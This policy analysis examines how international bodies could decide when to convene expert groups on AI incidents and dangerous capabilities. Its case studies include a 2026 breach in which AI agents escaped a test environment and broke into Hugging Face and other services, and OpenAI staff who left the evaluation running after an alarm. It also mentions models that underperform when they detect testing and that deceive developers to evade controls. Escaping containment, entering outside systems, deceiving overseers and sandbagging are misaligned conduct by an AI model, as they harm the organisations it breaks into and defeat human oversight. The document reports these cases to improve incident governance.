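### Four faults in the rules

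The April version of the paper named three faults that recur in the rules for AI incidents, and a later version added a fourth.

One option is to trigger a response only after harm is confirmed. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer may see the theft but cannot follow what the thieves do with the model, and a hospital that later treats the victims will not know about the theft, so neither can establish that the theft led to the injuries. Developers also have the least reason to volunteer what they know, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a reason for mandatory reporting.

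Rules also tend to judge incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so an assessor who judged them separately would never escalate. Grouping incidents requires somebody who can see incidents across companies, and sometimes even that is not enough. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors pieced together the Russian campaign, and three of its four linked incidents had left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. The links came to light months or years later, after a window of 30 to 90 days would have closed. A simple remedy would be to let new evidence reopen the window.

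The third fault is a threshold that nobody can measure. The EU's AI Act treats any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. To use this as a trigger, an official would first have to list the obligations, decide what would infringe each one and work out how an infringement would show up in a company's data. A court can do that over a year or two. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators agree on measurable proxies beforehand and test them in tabletop exercises on real cases.

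Lastly, most rules treat a continuous harm as if it were an event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around half a million people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This problem has no start or end date and crosses borders every week, so under criterion 6 it would be escalated permanently, which would make the trigger useless. Bank supervisors expect a certain level of fraud losses and step in when losses rise unusually fast or exceed an agreed tolerance. The same approach would suit chatbots, but first the companies would have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, whereas Anthropic looks for conversations that could distort a user's judgment or view of reality, so their figures can't yet be compared.

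The study's ten incidents cannot represent every type of risk. The researchers scored them using a framework they had designed themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. They assessed the law as it stood in April 2026. Half of the incidents escalated, but the researchers had chosen them to cover a range of difficult types, so a standing body cannot use that share to predict how many of its own reports would escalate. Most importantly for anyone who wants to use the framework as a trigger, the test does not measure how often the framework would raise a false alarm.

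### Thresholds that are too low or too high

Numerical thresholds would solve the problem of measurement, but it matters where they are set. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at banks and other financial firms, sets them low. An incident normally counts as major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds. These include more than 10% of clients or more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and a cost above €100,000. A bank can check most of these quickly from its own records. Under DORA, smaller incidents with the same root cause can also count together over six months, a much longer window than in the AI framework.

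SB 53 sets far higher thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its list of critical safety incidents is somewhat wider. It includes the theft of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. The only item that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out.

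The break-in at Hugging Face shows the gap between DORA and SB 53. The agents were active there over three days, so a similar attack on a critical service at a bank would have passed DORA's 24-hour mark. The break-in would not have counted under SB 53's clause on loss of control, because nobody was hurt. The clause on deception might apply, but lawyers could dispute that, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and not their honesty.

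Neither DORA nor SB 53 sets a good threshold for convening an international expert group. DORA's thresholds suit a supervisor who expects a steady flow of reports and has staff to read them, while SB 53's suit a catastrophe, when a group would arrive too late to warn anyone. A better threshold for AI would be low and based on something easy to count, such as the number of outside organisations whose systems a model has entered without permission, or the number of hours it ran before its developer could stop it.

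### What would have fired after the Hugging Face breach

The breach came three months after the framework, so it is a fair test if the assessor uses only information that was public on each date.

| Date in 2026 | What was public | Result under the framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face; nobody knew whose | Alert, as a near miss (criterion 8) |
| 21 July | The models were OpenAI's and had escaped a test environment | Escalate, for loss of control (criterion 3) |
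| 28 July | The models had also used accounts on four other services; OpenAI had deactivated the research model | Signs of a pattern (criterion 4); criterion 3 now depends on its wording |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed earlier warnings; Anthropic and Meta had reported break-ins by their own models | Signs of a pattern across developers (criterion 4) |

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, so criterion 1 was easy to assess. The company did not know which model was involved and was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' data. It had removed the intruder and had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that developers download from it. The disclosure does not show harm at level 4 or harm that was still spreading. The incident still warrants an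 alert as a near miss, because tampering with those public files could have harmed developers in many countries, and other platforms run similar systems.

16 July is an alert if criterion 3 is applied as Gomez and colleagues applied it in their own test. When an unidentified operator's agent attacked the software maintainer, they assumed that its developer could still intervene. One could argue from a stricter reading for escalation on the same day, because nobody can have confirmed that a developer is able to stop a model if nobody knows who developed it.

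Five days later OpenAI named its own models and described how they had got out, and criterion 3 applied. In the flowchart, this criterion depends on whether the developer lacks a "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system. On 21 July OpenAI wrote about stricter controls but did not say that it had shut the models down. A week later it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. An assessor considering the case on 29 July could have concluded that the developer was back in control of that model and moved on to criterion 4.

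The paper's summary describes the same condition as a system that "has evaded the control of its frontier developer". That was true on 21 July and is still true. The brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a third version, in which loss of control means that humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This is a good definition for an assessment, but an official with a day to decide would struggle with the word "reliably". The "has evaded" version is best for a trigger, because the condition does not lapse while people deliberate, and a company cannot end it by issuing a reassuring update.

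The later disclosures mostly strengthened the case for treating several events as one. On 28 July OpenAI also said that its models had accessed a few accounts in other evaluations, which points to a shared technical cause, but it did not say when. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that by 26 August Anthropic and Meta had both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. If those cases fell within 90 days, an assessor could have grouped them as the same behaviour in different models. Under criterion 4, however, the assessor only adds up the harm, and no public information clearly placed even the total at level 4. A body that wants to act when three leading developers report the same failure within weeks would have to make the pattern itself a reason to escalate.

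The reported facts also kept changing. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, with findings on customer content, and then corrected the stated duration, the description of the datasets and, on 30 July, the role of third parties. None of these corrections would have changed the result under criterion 3, which is a strength of a trigger that rests on one simple fact.

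OpenAI knew about the incident well before the public did. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, Axios reported, and staff traced it to agents moving through the network with the help of an improvised message board. They decided not to stop the evaluation. If the company had been required to report this to an outside body, an assessor could have taken it up 24 days before the public announcement. The incident might not have met the flowchart's wording, because OpenAI could presumably still have shut the agents down on 27 June, but it probably would have met the wording about evading control.

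Better rules alone might not have produced a report. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams saw agents use the message board and reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They had the server rebuilt, and testing resumed. Even inside one company, the decision-makers lacked facts that would have changed their decision. An outside body can assess only what someone has recognised as worth reporting.

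### How many false alarms to expect

A trigger that catches serious incidents will also catch some that only look serious at first. Because serious incidents are rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber them. As an invented example, suppose a standing body receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 5 warrant an expert group. If its trigger catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly fires on 2% of the other 995, it will fire correctly 4 times and wrongly about 20 times.

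| Stage | Justified | Unjustified | Share justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All reports | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| After the trigger | 4 | about 20 | 17% |
| After a second screen | 3.6 | about 2 | 64% |

Even with an error rate of 2%, five out of six groups would meet for no good reason. In general, if *p* is the share of reports that deserve a group, *s* the share of those that the trigger catches and *f* the share of the others on which it wrongly fires, then the share of groups that are justified is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* affects the result more than almost anything else. Better reporting can make the problem worse by lowering *p*. If companies sent in 4,000 reports a year and still only 5 were serious, the same trigger would produce 4 justified groups and about 80 unjustified ones.

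Now suppose that an official and two advisers review every report that sets off the trigger before anyone calls the experts, and that this second screen keeps 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones. The body then convenes between five and six groups a year instead of 24, most of them for true cases.

Each year, the second screen avoids about 18 unnecessary groups but raises the number of missed serious cases from 1 to 1.4. It is worth having unless missing a serious case is more than about 45 times as bad as convening a group unnecessarily. For most incidents, it seems safe to assume that it isn't. It clearly is for a stolen model that could help someone build a biological weapon, so such cases should skip the second screen.

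The calculation favors the second screen by assuming that its errors are independent of the trigger's. If both rely on the company's own account, a misleading report will get past both. If the screen let through half of the false cases instead of a tenth, about 10 groups would still be convened unnecessarily.

The data are still too poor to replace these invented figures with real ones. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news articles on AI incidents one to four days after they first appear, but the AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, adds most entries weeks or months after the event. When researchers reviewed the database in 2024, only 214 of its more than 750 incidents had detailed annotations on harm. More than a third of recent incidents have no known developer. Data on near misses are even scarcer, since neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires companies to report a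 near miss by itself. A standing body could start by testing its trigger for a year without convening anyone, and counting how often incidents meet the criteria.

### Automatic or discretionary

The main advantage of an automatic trigger is that it protects officials when a company or its home government presses for delay, because an official who can point to a rule is harder to pressure than one who has to defend a personal judgment. With a published rule, the UN panel could also have answered the question from Tucker and colleagues about why it took up this incident first, by naming the criterion and the date. It would still have had to defend treating the breach as a problem of AI agents more than of corporate oversight, because a trigger doesn't determine how a group frames its subject.

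Automatic triggers have other weaknesses besides false alarms. People who report incidents can learn to describe them so that they fall just short of the threshold. Lists also go out of date. When COVID-19 appeared, it was not among the four always-notifiable diseases, so it could be notified only under the more open questions in Annex 2. Gomez and colleagues expect criterion 3 to need regular updates for the same reason.

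Discretion copes better with surprises than fixed criteria do, and it lets officials consider factors the criteria omit, such as whether another body is already responding. But a discretionary trigger on its own creates no record when the official does nothing. If a convening authority passes over 5 serious incidents in a year without saying so, it will look to outsiders as if there were none.

The arithmetic supports combining automatic and discretionary triggers, and health already has a version of this. For AI, a standing body could convene a group automatically under criterion 3, once the developer has admitted the facts or independent evidence supports them. For any other incident that the framework would escalate, a named official would have 48 hours to decide and would have to publish reasons for a refusal. The same official could convene a group about an event that fits no criterion,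 and would also receive alerts, with no deadline for acting on them.

Under these rules, the Hugging Face breach would have been reported to the official on 16 July and a group would have been formed on 21 July. The later reports from Anthropic and Meta might have set off the same trigger twice more within weeks. One group could have handled all three cases if its mandate allowed it to add incidents with the same cause, and the body would not have had to look for new members each time.

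## Triggers based on new capabilities

When a model gains a dangerous new ability, nothing has gone wrong yet, so there is no victim to report it. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the intruders on its own servers and reported them. The evidence of a new ability is usually a test result, and the developer holds both the result and the model. An outside body learns of the ability when the developer announces it, and can check it only as far as the developer, or the developer's government, allows.

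The flowchart by Gomez and colleagues avoids most of this difficulty because its condition on weapons applies once a model has given somebody expert-level help. A capability threshold would apply a little earlier, when tests show that the model could give such help, which would leave time to add safeguards before anyone misuses it.

Breakthroughs are also hard to date. Investigators can often find the start of an intrusion in the logs, but an ability grows during training and becomes visible only when someone tests for it. The interval from event to notification therefore has no firm starting point.

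False alarms are also harder to recognise than they are after an accident, when an investigation usually shows how bad the accident was. If a body raises the alarm over a model and nothing happens, the alarm may have been mistaken, or the developer may have restricted the model and users may have repaired their software in time. A body that cannot tell which happened will struggle to estimate its false-alarm rate, let alone reduce it.

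### Four possible signals

A standing body could name a test and a score in advance as a trigger, for example on a test of whether a model can break into a simulated company network without human help. Everyone would then know beforehand what counts. But a developer that wants to stay below that score can test less thoroughly, and a model may underperform when it detects that it is being tested. Tests also cover only the dangers their designers thought of. Even an accurate high score is open to dispute, because an undefended simulated network is easier to break into than a real bank's network.

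The developer's own risk classification is quicker, because its staff see the evidence first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that links levels of capability to safeguards. But these companies also have the most to lose from a high rating, and they can redefine a level that becomes inconvenient. They can also be biased towards a high rating, since calling a model too dangerous to sell can advertise how capable it is. This signal doesn't cover developers that have no framework, and different companies' levels aren't equivalent.

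Outside experts can issue a warning, as the EU's scientific panel can through a qualified alert. They have less reason than insiders to play down a danger, but they usually have less access, so they may notice it late or not at all. They also disagree with one another, and some have their own interests.

A paper, product launch or news report can trigger a response by unexpectedly revealing a new capability. This signal is the easiest to see and requires no measurement by officials, but it often comes last, when a method has already been published or a model released for download and neither can be recalled. WHO's 2012 meeting on laboratory-made bird flu was unusual because the experts met before the journals had published the full papers. Announcements can also be exaggerated, and a developer that says nothing will never set off this trigger.

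No single one of these signals is reliable enough to oblige a body to convene a group. If two occur together, and at least one comes from outside the developer, it would be reasonable to require the responsible official to decide within 48 hours whether to convene one, as in the procedure suggested above for incidents.

### What experts want from thresholds

The fullest evidence on expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The researchers invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts. In September and October 2024, 166 of those invited rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

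| Statement | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Outside actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| The limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and assess | 1.21 |
| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) | 1.20 |
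| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents thus wanted outsiders to verify thresholds but doubted that the available tests were good enough. They agreed less about consequences. Using capability thresholds to decide whether a developer should pause its work scored only 0.50 and was among the most divisive statements. Notifying an independent public body that a model has exceeded a capability threshold scored 1.16, but support was much weaker in the private sector (0.50) than among everyone else (1.33). The private sector made up only about a fifth of respondents, but it includes the companies that would have to notify the public body.

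Convening experts requires less of a company than pausing does, so it might attract broader support, but Schuett and colleagues did not ask about it in their survey. They also did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea at all, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds look desirable. About 61% of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The responses also predate the models of 2026, which may have changed some opinions.

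In the survey, "capability threshold" meant a combination of what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and "red line" meant an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A trigger for convening experts should depend on the ability alone, because judging the safeguards is the experts' job once they meet. Respondents agreed (1.13) that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability, so a trigger that required an answer first might never operate.

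### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Guterres took up a phrase about convening states from a joint statement that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the same day. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN member states to build on existing international mechanisms and consider founding an international institution that would issue standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

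Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Call. They included the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Spain, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, 2026). Russia did not sign either, so the Call began without any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Other leaders can still endorse it.

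The absence of the United States and China matters most because their companies build most of the leading models. An institution without them could still set standards and convene its members, but it would have to rely on press releases or cooperative companies to learn that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

The Call sets no thresholds and does not name the capabilities that would count, the tests that would measure them or the people who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. That is normal for a political statement, and specific thresholds would probably have meant fewer signatures. But the institution would have to verify that a model had crossed a threshold before it could convene anyone in response, so the trigger's success would depend on these details.

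If states met because a model had crossed a capability threshold, they would need an expert assessment. Two of the signatories' other requests would help a small group produce one: independent evaluators with enough access to models before release, and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. Governments could start on both without waiting for a new institution.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

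On 25 November 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. The news surprised WHO, and its Emergency Committee was of no use because there was no outbreak. In December WHO announced that it would set up an expert advisory committee on human genome editing. It named the members in February 2019, and they first met in Geneva on 18 and 19 March.

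The second interval, from public disclosure to first meeting, was 113 days, and the third was one day. At the end of its first meeting, the committee advised that it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed with clinical uses of heritable editing at that time and called for a central registry of research. It published its full recommendations and governance framework on 12 July 2021, almost 28 months later.

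The committee gave its first advice quickly because most of the field already agreed. In December 2015, an international summit of scientists had also called it irresponsible to proceed. The delay came earlier, while WHO set up the committee and found members. If WHO had already had a procedure and a roster of experts, it might have published the same advice before Christmas.

A capability trigger could have prompted action much sooner. In April 2015, another Chinese team published the first experiments in editing human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies. If WHO had treated that paper as the trigger, it would have had three and a half years to agree on rules and set up the registry.

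An earlier committee might still not have stopped the experiment, since He Jiankui went ahead despite the summit's statement. Secrecy was the bigger obstacle. Several American scientists later acknowledged that they had known of his plans, but they had no obvious international body to report them to. The committee's 2021 recommendations included a mechanism for reporting illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe research. An AI body would need a similar mechanism, because employees and outside testers will often know about a new capability months before the public does.

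### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced coding and reasoning abilities, but withheld it from commercial release. The company instead launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (City AM, *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*). Nobody had reported an attack, so the only signal was the model's capabilities.

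Financial authorities were among the first to react. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its representatives discussed the model on 15 April, eight days after the announcement, according to Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*. The timing was lucky, because the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank held their spring meetings that week. If Anthropic had announced the model in early June, there might have been no such gathering to use.

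The discussion led to an exchange of information. Tiff Macklem, head of the FSB's main risk-monitoring committee, said the FSB would share what was available with its members, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). He added that there was "no immediate crisis", and officials were still weighing the model's risks against those from private credit and the energy crisis. Business Today (2026) reported that by 18 May Anthropic was preparing to brief FSB members at the request of the board's chair, Andrew Bailey. Nearly six weeks had passed, and the members had not yet heard from Anthropic.

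In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) published 12 draft practices for the responsible use of AI by financial firms. Its members had worked on an accelerated timetable, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*, but the draft covered how banks should adopt AI, not what Mythos could do to them. At the end of August, Bailey warned G20 finance ministers in a letter that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system. The Financial Stability Board was still "looking at what steps it can take" in response.

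The G7 already had a Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the financial sector. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on 18 May, 41 days after the announcement. Their communiqué (G7, 2026) said that, because of recent frontier models, the group was making additional efforts to map the risks and opportunities of AI for cybersecurity. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that the experts and the ministers' deputies would work on concrete measures over the coming month, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

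A month later, on 17 June, the leaders asked the same group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", much the same task the ministers had already given it, in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Katayama said in an interview published on 2 July that common criteria were still to be discussed, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). The Bank of Canada (2026) listed the group's recent publications that month, and the only one on AI was a statement from 2025.

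The next concrete step came on 15 October, 191 days after the announcement, when G7 finance ministers agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks and use the results to revise their manuals, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials gave no date for the exercises. The Cyber Expert Group had completed another exercise on 18 May, but HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) explains that it continued a series and built on a 2024 simulation, so it should not be counted as a response to Mythos.

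The G7's national cybersecurity agencies have a separate working group. According to France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), the group held a plenary meeting on 27 May and issued a statement on closer coordination.

National authorities did more in the first weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute gained access to the model and by mid-April had published the only independent report on the model's cyber capabilities, according to The American Bazaar. Japan brought government, banks and technology suppliers together on 24 April, and a working group of practitioners met on 14 May (Financial Services Agency, *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”*, 2026). In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury set out practical steps for financial firms.

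As far as the public record shows, no international body convened a new temporary group for Mythos or published its own assessment of the model. Bodies with scheduled meetings added Mythos to their next agenda, and those with standing experts assigned them additional work on it. This was a reasonable way to share information. But nobody asked the experts to answer a narrow question by a deadline, such as which common banking systems to repair first, and without an attack there was little pressure to do so.

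Access was the other obstacle. Officials at the FSB's April meeting worried that having so little access put financial systems outside the United States at a disadvantage. In June President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and G7 leaders began discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to restore access for some countries and companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. An international group that had started work in April could have lost access to its evidence before it finished.

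Not everyone thought the news called for urgency. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents stock exchanges, discussed the model in its cybersecurity working group. Its paper *Mythos* recommended "appropriate seriousness, rather than undue alarm" and stronger use of existing defences. Exchanges have a commercial interest in calm markets, but they know their own systems well. A rapid-response group could have tested their view against Anthropic's evidence and the British institute's findings.

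The case suggests that the trigger could simply be a developer's decision to withhold or restrict a model because of what it can do. This trigger needs no agreed score, and anyone could have seen it met on 7 April. However, a company could attract attention by withholding a model that is not especially dangerous. The second signal from outside would help to catch this. A company could also avoid the trigger by keeping a model internal and saying nothing. Only a duty to notify a public body would address this, and that is the duty the survey's private-sector respondents were least enthusiastic about.

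### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. In June 2025, Shamir and Khullar had given METR's figure as about seven months in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*.

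If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this to some of the gaps that matter to a standing body.

| Gap | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62 days, from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach to the UN panel's brief | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 286 days, from that disclosure to the next Global Dialogue | 6-fold | 2.5-fold |
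| One year, between two annual reports | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Two years | 100-fold | 11-fold |

An assessment that takes 62 days will usually still be useful when it appears, but one that waits for the next annual report may describe models that can only handle tasks a tenth as long as the newest models can. This pace is a strong argument for letting experts work between sessions.

By the same formula, models take *d* × log₂ *k* months to reach a fixed threshold set at *k* times the current record. They would reach a threshold of four times the record in about 7 months, and one of ten times the record in about 12. Under the older doubling time, the tenfold threshold would have lasted 23 months. A body that planned its reviews around the 2025 figure would therefore expect models to cross that threshold almost a year too late.

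Once the leading model crosses a threshold, its competitors are likely to follow, and a trigger that responds to every crossing would soon call a group for each new release. The trigger should therefore respond only to the first crossing, with a higher tier already in place. The workload depends on how far apart the tiers are. If each tier is four times as high as the one below, the body can expect a new crossing about every seven months. If each is ten times as high, it can expect about one a year. The survey's respondents also favoured several tiers of capability thresholds (0.90), though for decisions about safeguards.

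A body should revise its thresholds by adding tiers at the top and replacing tests that have become too easy. It should not raise a threshold just because many models have passed it, since an ability that is dangerous in one model is still dangerous when ten models have it. If the body learns that it overestimated the danger, it should publish the evidence. States could agree on which kinds of ability count and what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and leave the numbers to a technical group that reviews them every three or four months. If every new number needed a vote of the General Assembly, most would be out of date by the time they were adopted.

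METR's figure measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, not the danger it poses. A model that completes tasks ten times as long is not ten times as likely to cause harm, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well others defend themselves. Progress on software also does not show how fast models are improving at biology or persuasion. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again, but far too low for someone who gets one attempt. Progress is also less even than the smooth curve suggests, because the public gets new abilities only when a model is released. The record may stay the same over a given 62 days, or it may triple. The trend may also slow down or speed up again, as it has since 2025.

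Real incidents can help show whether a threshold is in the right place. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, describes incident monitoring as a source of evidence for identifying and refining red lines. The Hugging Face breach provided such evidence by showing that OpenAI's models could break into a real company's systems in July 2026. A threshold for autonomous hacking therefore belongs below the score those models would have earned on a test of that ability at the time.

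## Choosing the members within days

Once a trigger is met, the convening authority has to find people who understand the event, can start at once, have no stake in the answer and are acceptable to governments in different parts of the world. The UN took 140 days to choose the 40 members of its AI panel, from opening applications on 25 September 2025 to appointing the members on 12 February 2026. A group meant to meet within a week has no time for an open call, so the authority has to do most of the selection before an event occurs.

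### What haste damages

A group's size is a compromise between coverage and speed. If every member speaks for five minutes, one round of comments takes an hour in a group of 12 and three hours and twenty minutes in a group of 40. But a convener in a hurry may consult only the people who are easiest to reach. When WHO raised its influenza alert from phase 4 to phase 5 in 2009, it conferred with only part of its Emergency Committee. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), a review committee's report on the response, counted this among WHO's shortcomings and recommended inviting every member to all major deliberations.

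A convener in a hurry thinks first of specialists in whatever went wrong, and can leave out other disciplines the group needs. For an influenza pandemic, the review committee wanted virologists and epidemiologists, but also veterinary scientists, people with field experience, and experts in risk communication and in reviewing scientific literature. After a break-in by AI agents, the obvious candidates are people who test such agents and people who investigate cyberattacks. The convener is more likely to forget someone who knows what a similar attack would do to a hospital, because the group looks complete without that person.

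Choosing members quickly also narrows the range of regions they come from, because the experts a convener already knows tend to work in the same few countries. Language narrows the choice further. According to *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues, 2025), experts needed good English for a 2022 UN exercise that rehearsed an investigation of a suspected biological attack, and they would probably need it for a real mission too.

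People with inside knowledge are attractive candidates because they need no briefing. WHO deliberately includes some. When its committee discussed declaring a pandemic in 2009, representatives of eight countries with widespread outbreaks joined the meeting. Organizers in a hurry may fail to separate the people who explain what happened from those who judge what it means.

An expert can fill in a declaration of interests in a few minutes, but the body then has to check it and decide how to respond, and in an emergency the body may put off that decision. Publishing the members' names takes almost no time, so haste is a poor excuse for withholding them, although officials may still prefer to wait until the work is over.

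### Rosters vetted in advance

A roster lets a body do the slow part of the selection between emergencies. According to WHO's *IHR Expert Roster*, the Director-General appoints the experts on the list, including one at the request of each state that is party to the International Health Regulations. There are 196 parties, so governments could fill 196 places. Members of an Emergency Committee must come from this roster or from another of WHO's expert panels. WHO explains that an outsider can join only as a technical adviser, not as a member.

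WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees* explain why a small committee is drawn from a large pool. The pool can cover every region and branch of knowledge, and the committee can match the agenda of a particular meeting. But a balanced pool does not guarantee a balanced committee, since the Director-General may need five people with the same rare skill.

The UN Secretary-General has a roster for a more demanding job, investigating alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons on the ground. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) looks after the roster. There is no permanent team of investigators, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Governments can nominate experts at any time. Under the mechanism's guidelines, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1990, they should provide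 each nominee's fields of expertise, field experience, languages and availability at short notice. Senior consultants can help the Secretary-General evaluate the nominees. He should also identify "core teams" with the right mix of specialities beforehand, and agree with governments that he may contact their experts directly.

In July 2026 the roster listed 649 qualified experts for field missions, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). New nominees attend an online introduction. Some then take a basic course on planning a mission, collecting samples, interviewing witnesses and writing up findings, followed by courses in particular skills. UNODA has held seven basic courses since 2022, and the latest had 16 participants. If the others were about as large, the seven courses trained about 110 people, equal to about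 a sixth of the qualified experts on the roster. Others trained earlier, and in October 2025 UNODA held its first refresher course, partly for people who had taken their basic training more than five years before.

UNODA also tests the roster every year by contacting the experts and laboratories to see who responds and who is available. Governments can ask how their own nominees did, according to the newsletter's January 2026 issue. The annual test is the cheapest of UNODA's precautions and probably the most useful to copy, because a list of 600 names is of little use if nobody knows how many would respond.

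The UN aims to dispatch a team within 48 hours of the Secretary-General's decision to investigate. For the 2022 rehearsal, UNODA selected 19 experts from 16 countries to investigate an invented outbreak of plague in Berlin. Brackmann and colleagues conclude that the exercise showed the mechanism was ready, but they had all helped to organise or evaluate it. The experts also knew the dates in advance, so the exercise was a better test of their skills than of their availability.

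The UN has used the mechanism only three times, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, each time over the alleged use of chemical weapons. The team in Syria included people from WHO and the OPCW, so even this roster had help from organisations with their own experts. Western countries have nominated the most experts, and Latin America and the Caribbean the fewest. Donors pay for the training, and UNODA warned in January that funding for 2026 had become less predictable.

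An AI roster would need much more frequent updates. A plague specialist will probably still be one in five years, but an AI researcher may join a company next month and may know little about models released since the last update. Checking members' skills, employers and shareholdings every three months would be tedious but not expensive. Governments should not be the only ones to nominate members, because some would choose officials they can rely on over the best independent researchers.

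### The secret committee of 2009

WHO chose the 16 members of its 2009 influenza committee from a vetted roster of about 160 experts, but the committee still became the subject of a dispute. WHO publicly named only the chair, John Mackenzie. In June 2009, after consulting the committee, Director-General Margaret Chan declared a pandemic. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine and antiviral drugs but did not use much of them, because the disease was milder than many experts had feared.

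A year later, Cohen and Carter (2010) published *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Their strongest evidence concerned WHO's 2004 guidelines on vaccines and antivirals in a pandemic. Fred Hayden, who wrote the section on antivirals, confirmed that the drug company Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Roche made Tamiflu, which many governments later stockpiled. The experts who wrote two other sections had also received money from drug companies. They had declared such links in medical journals, but WHO did not print them in the guidelines and refused to release the experts' declarations.

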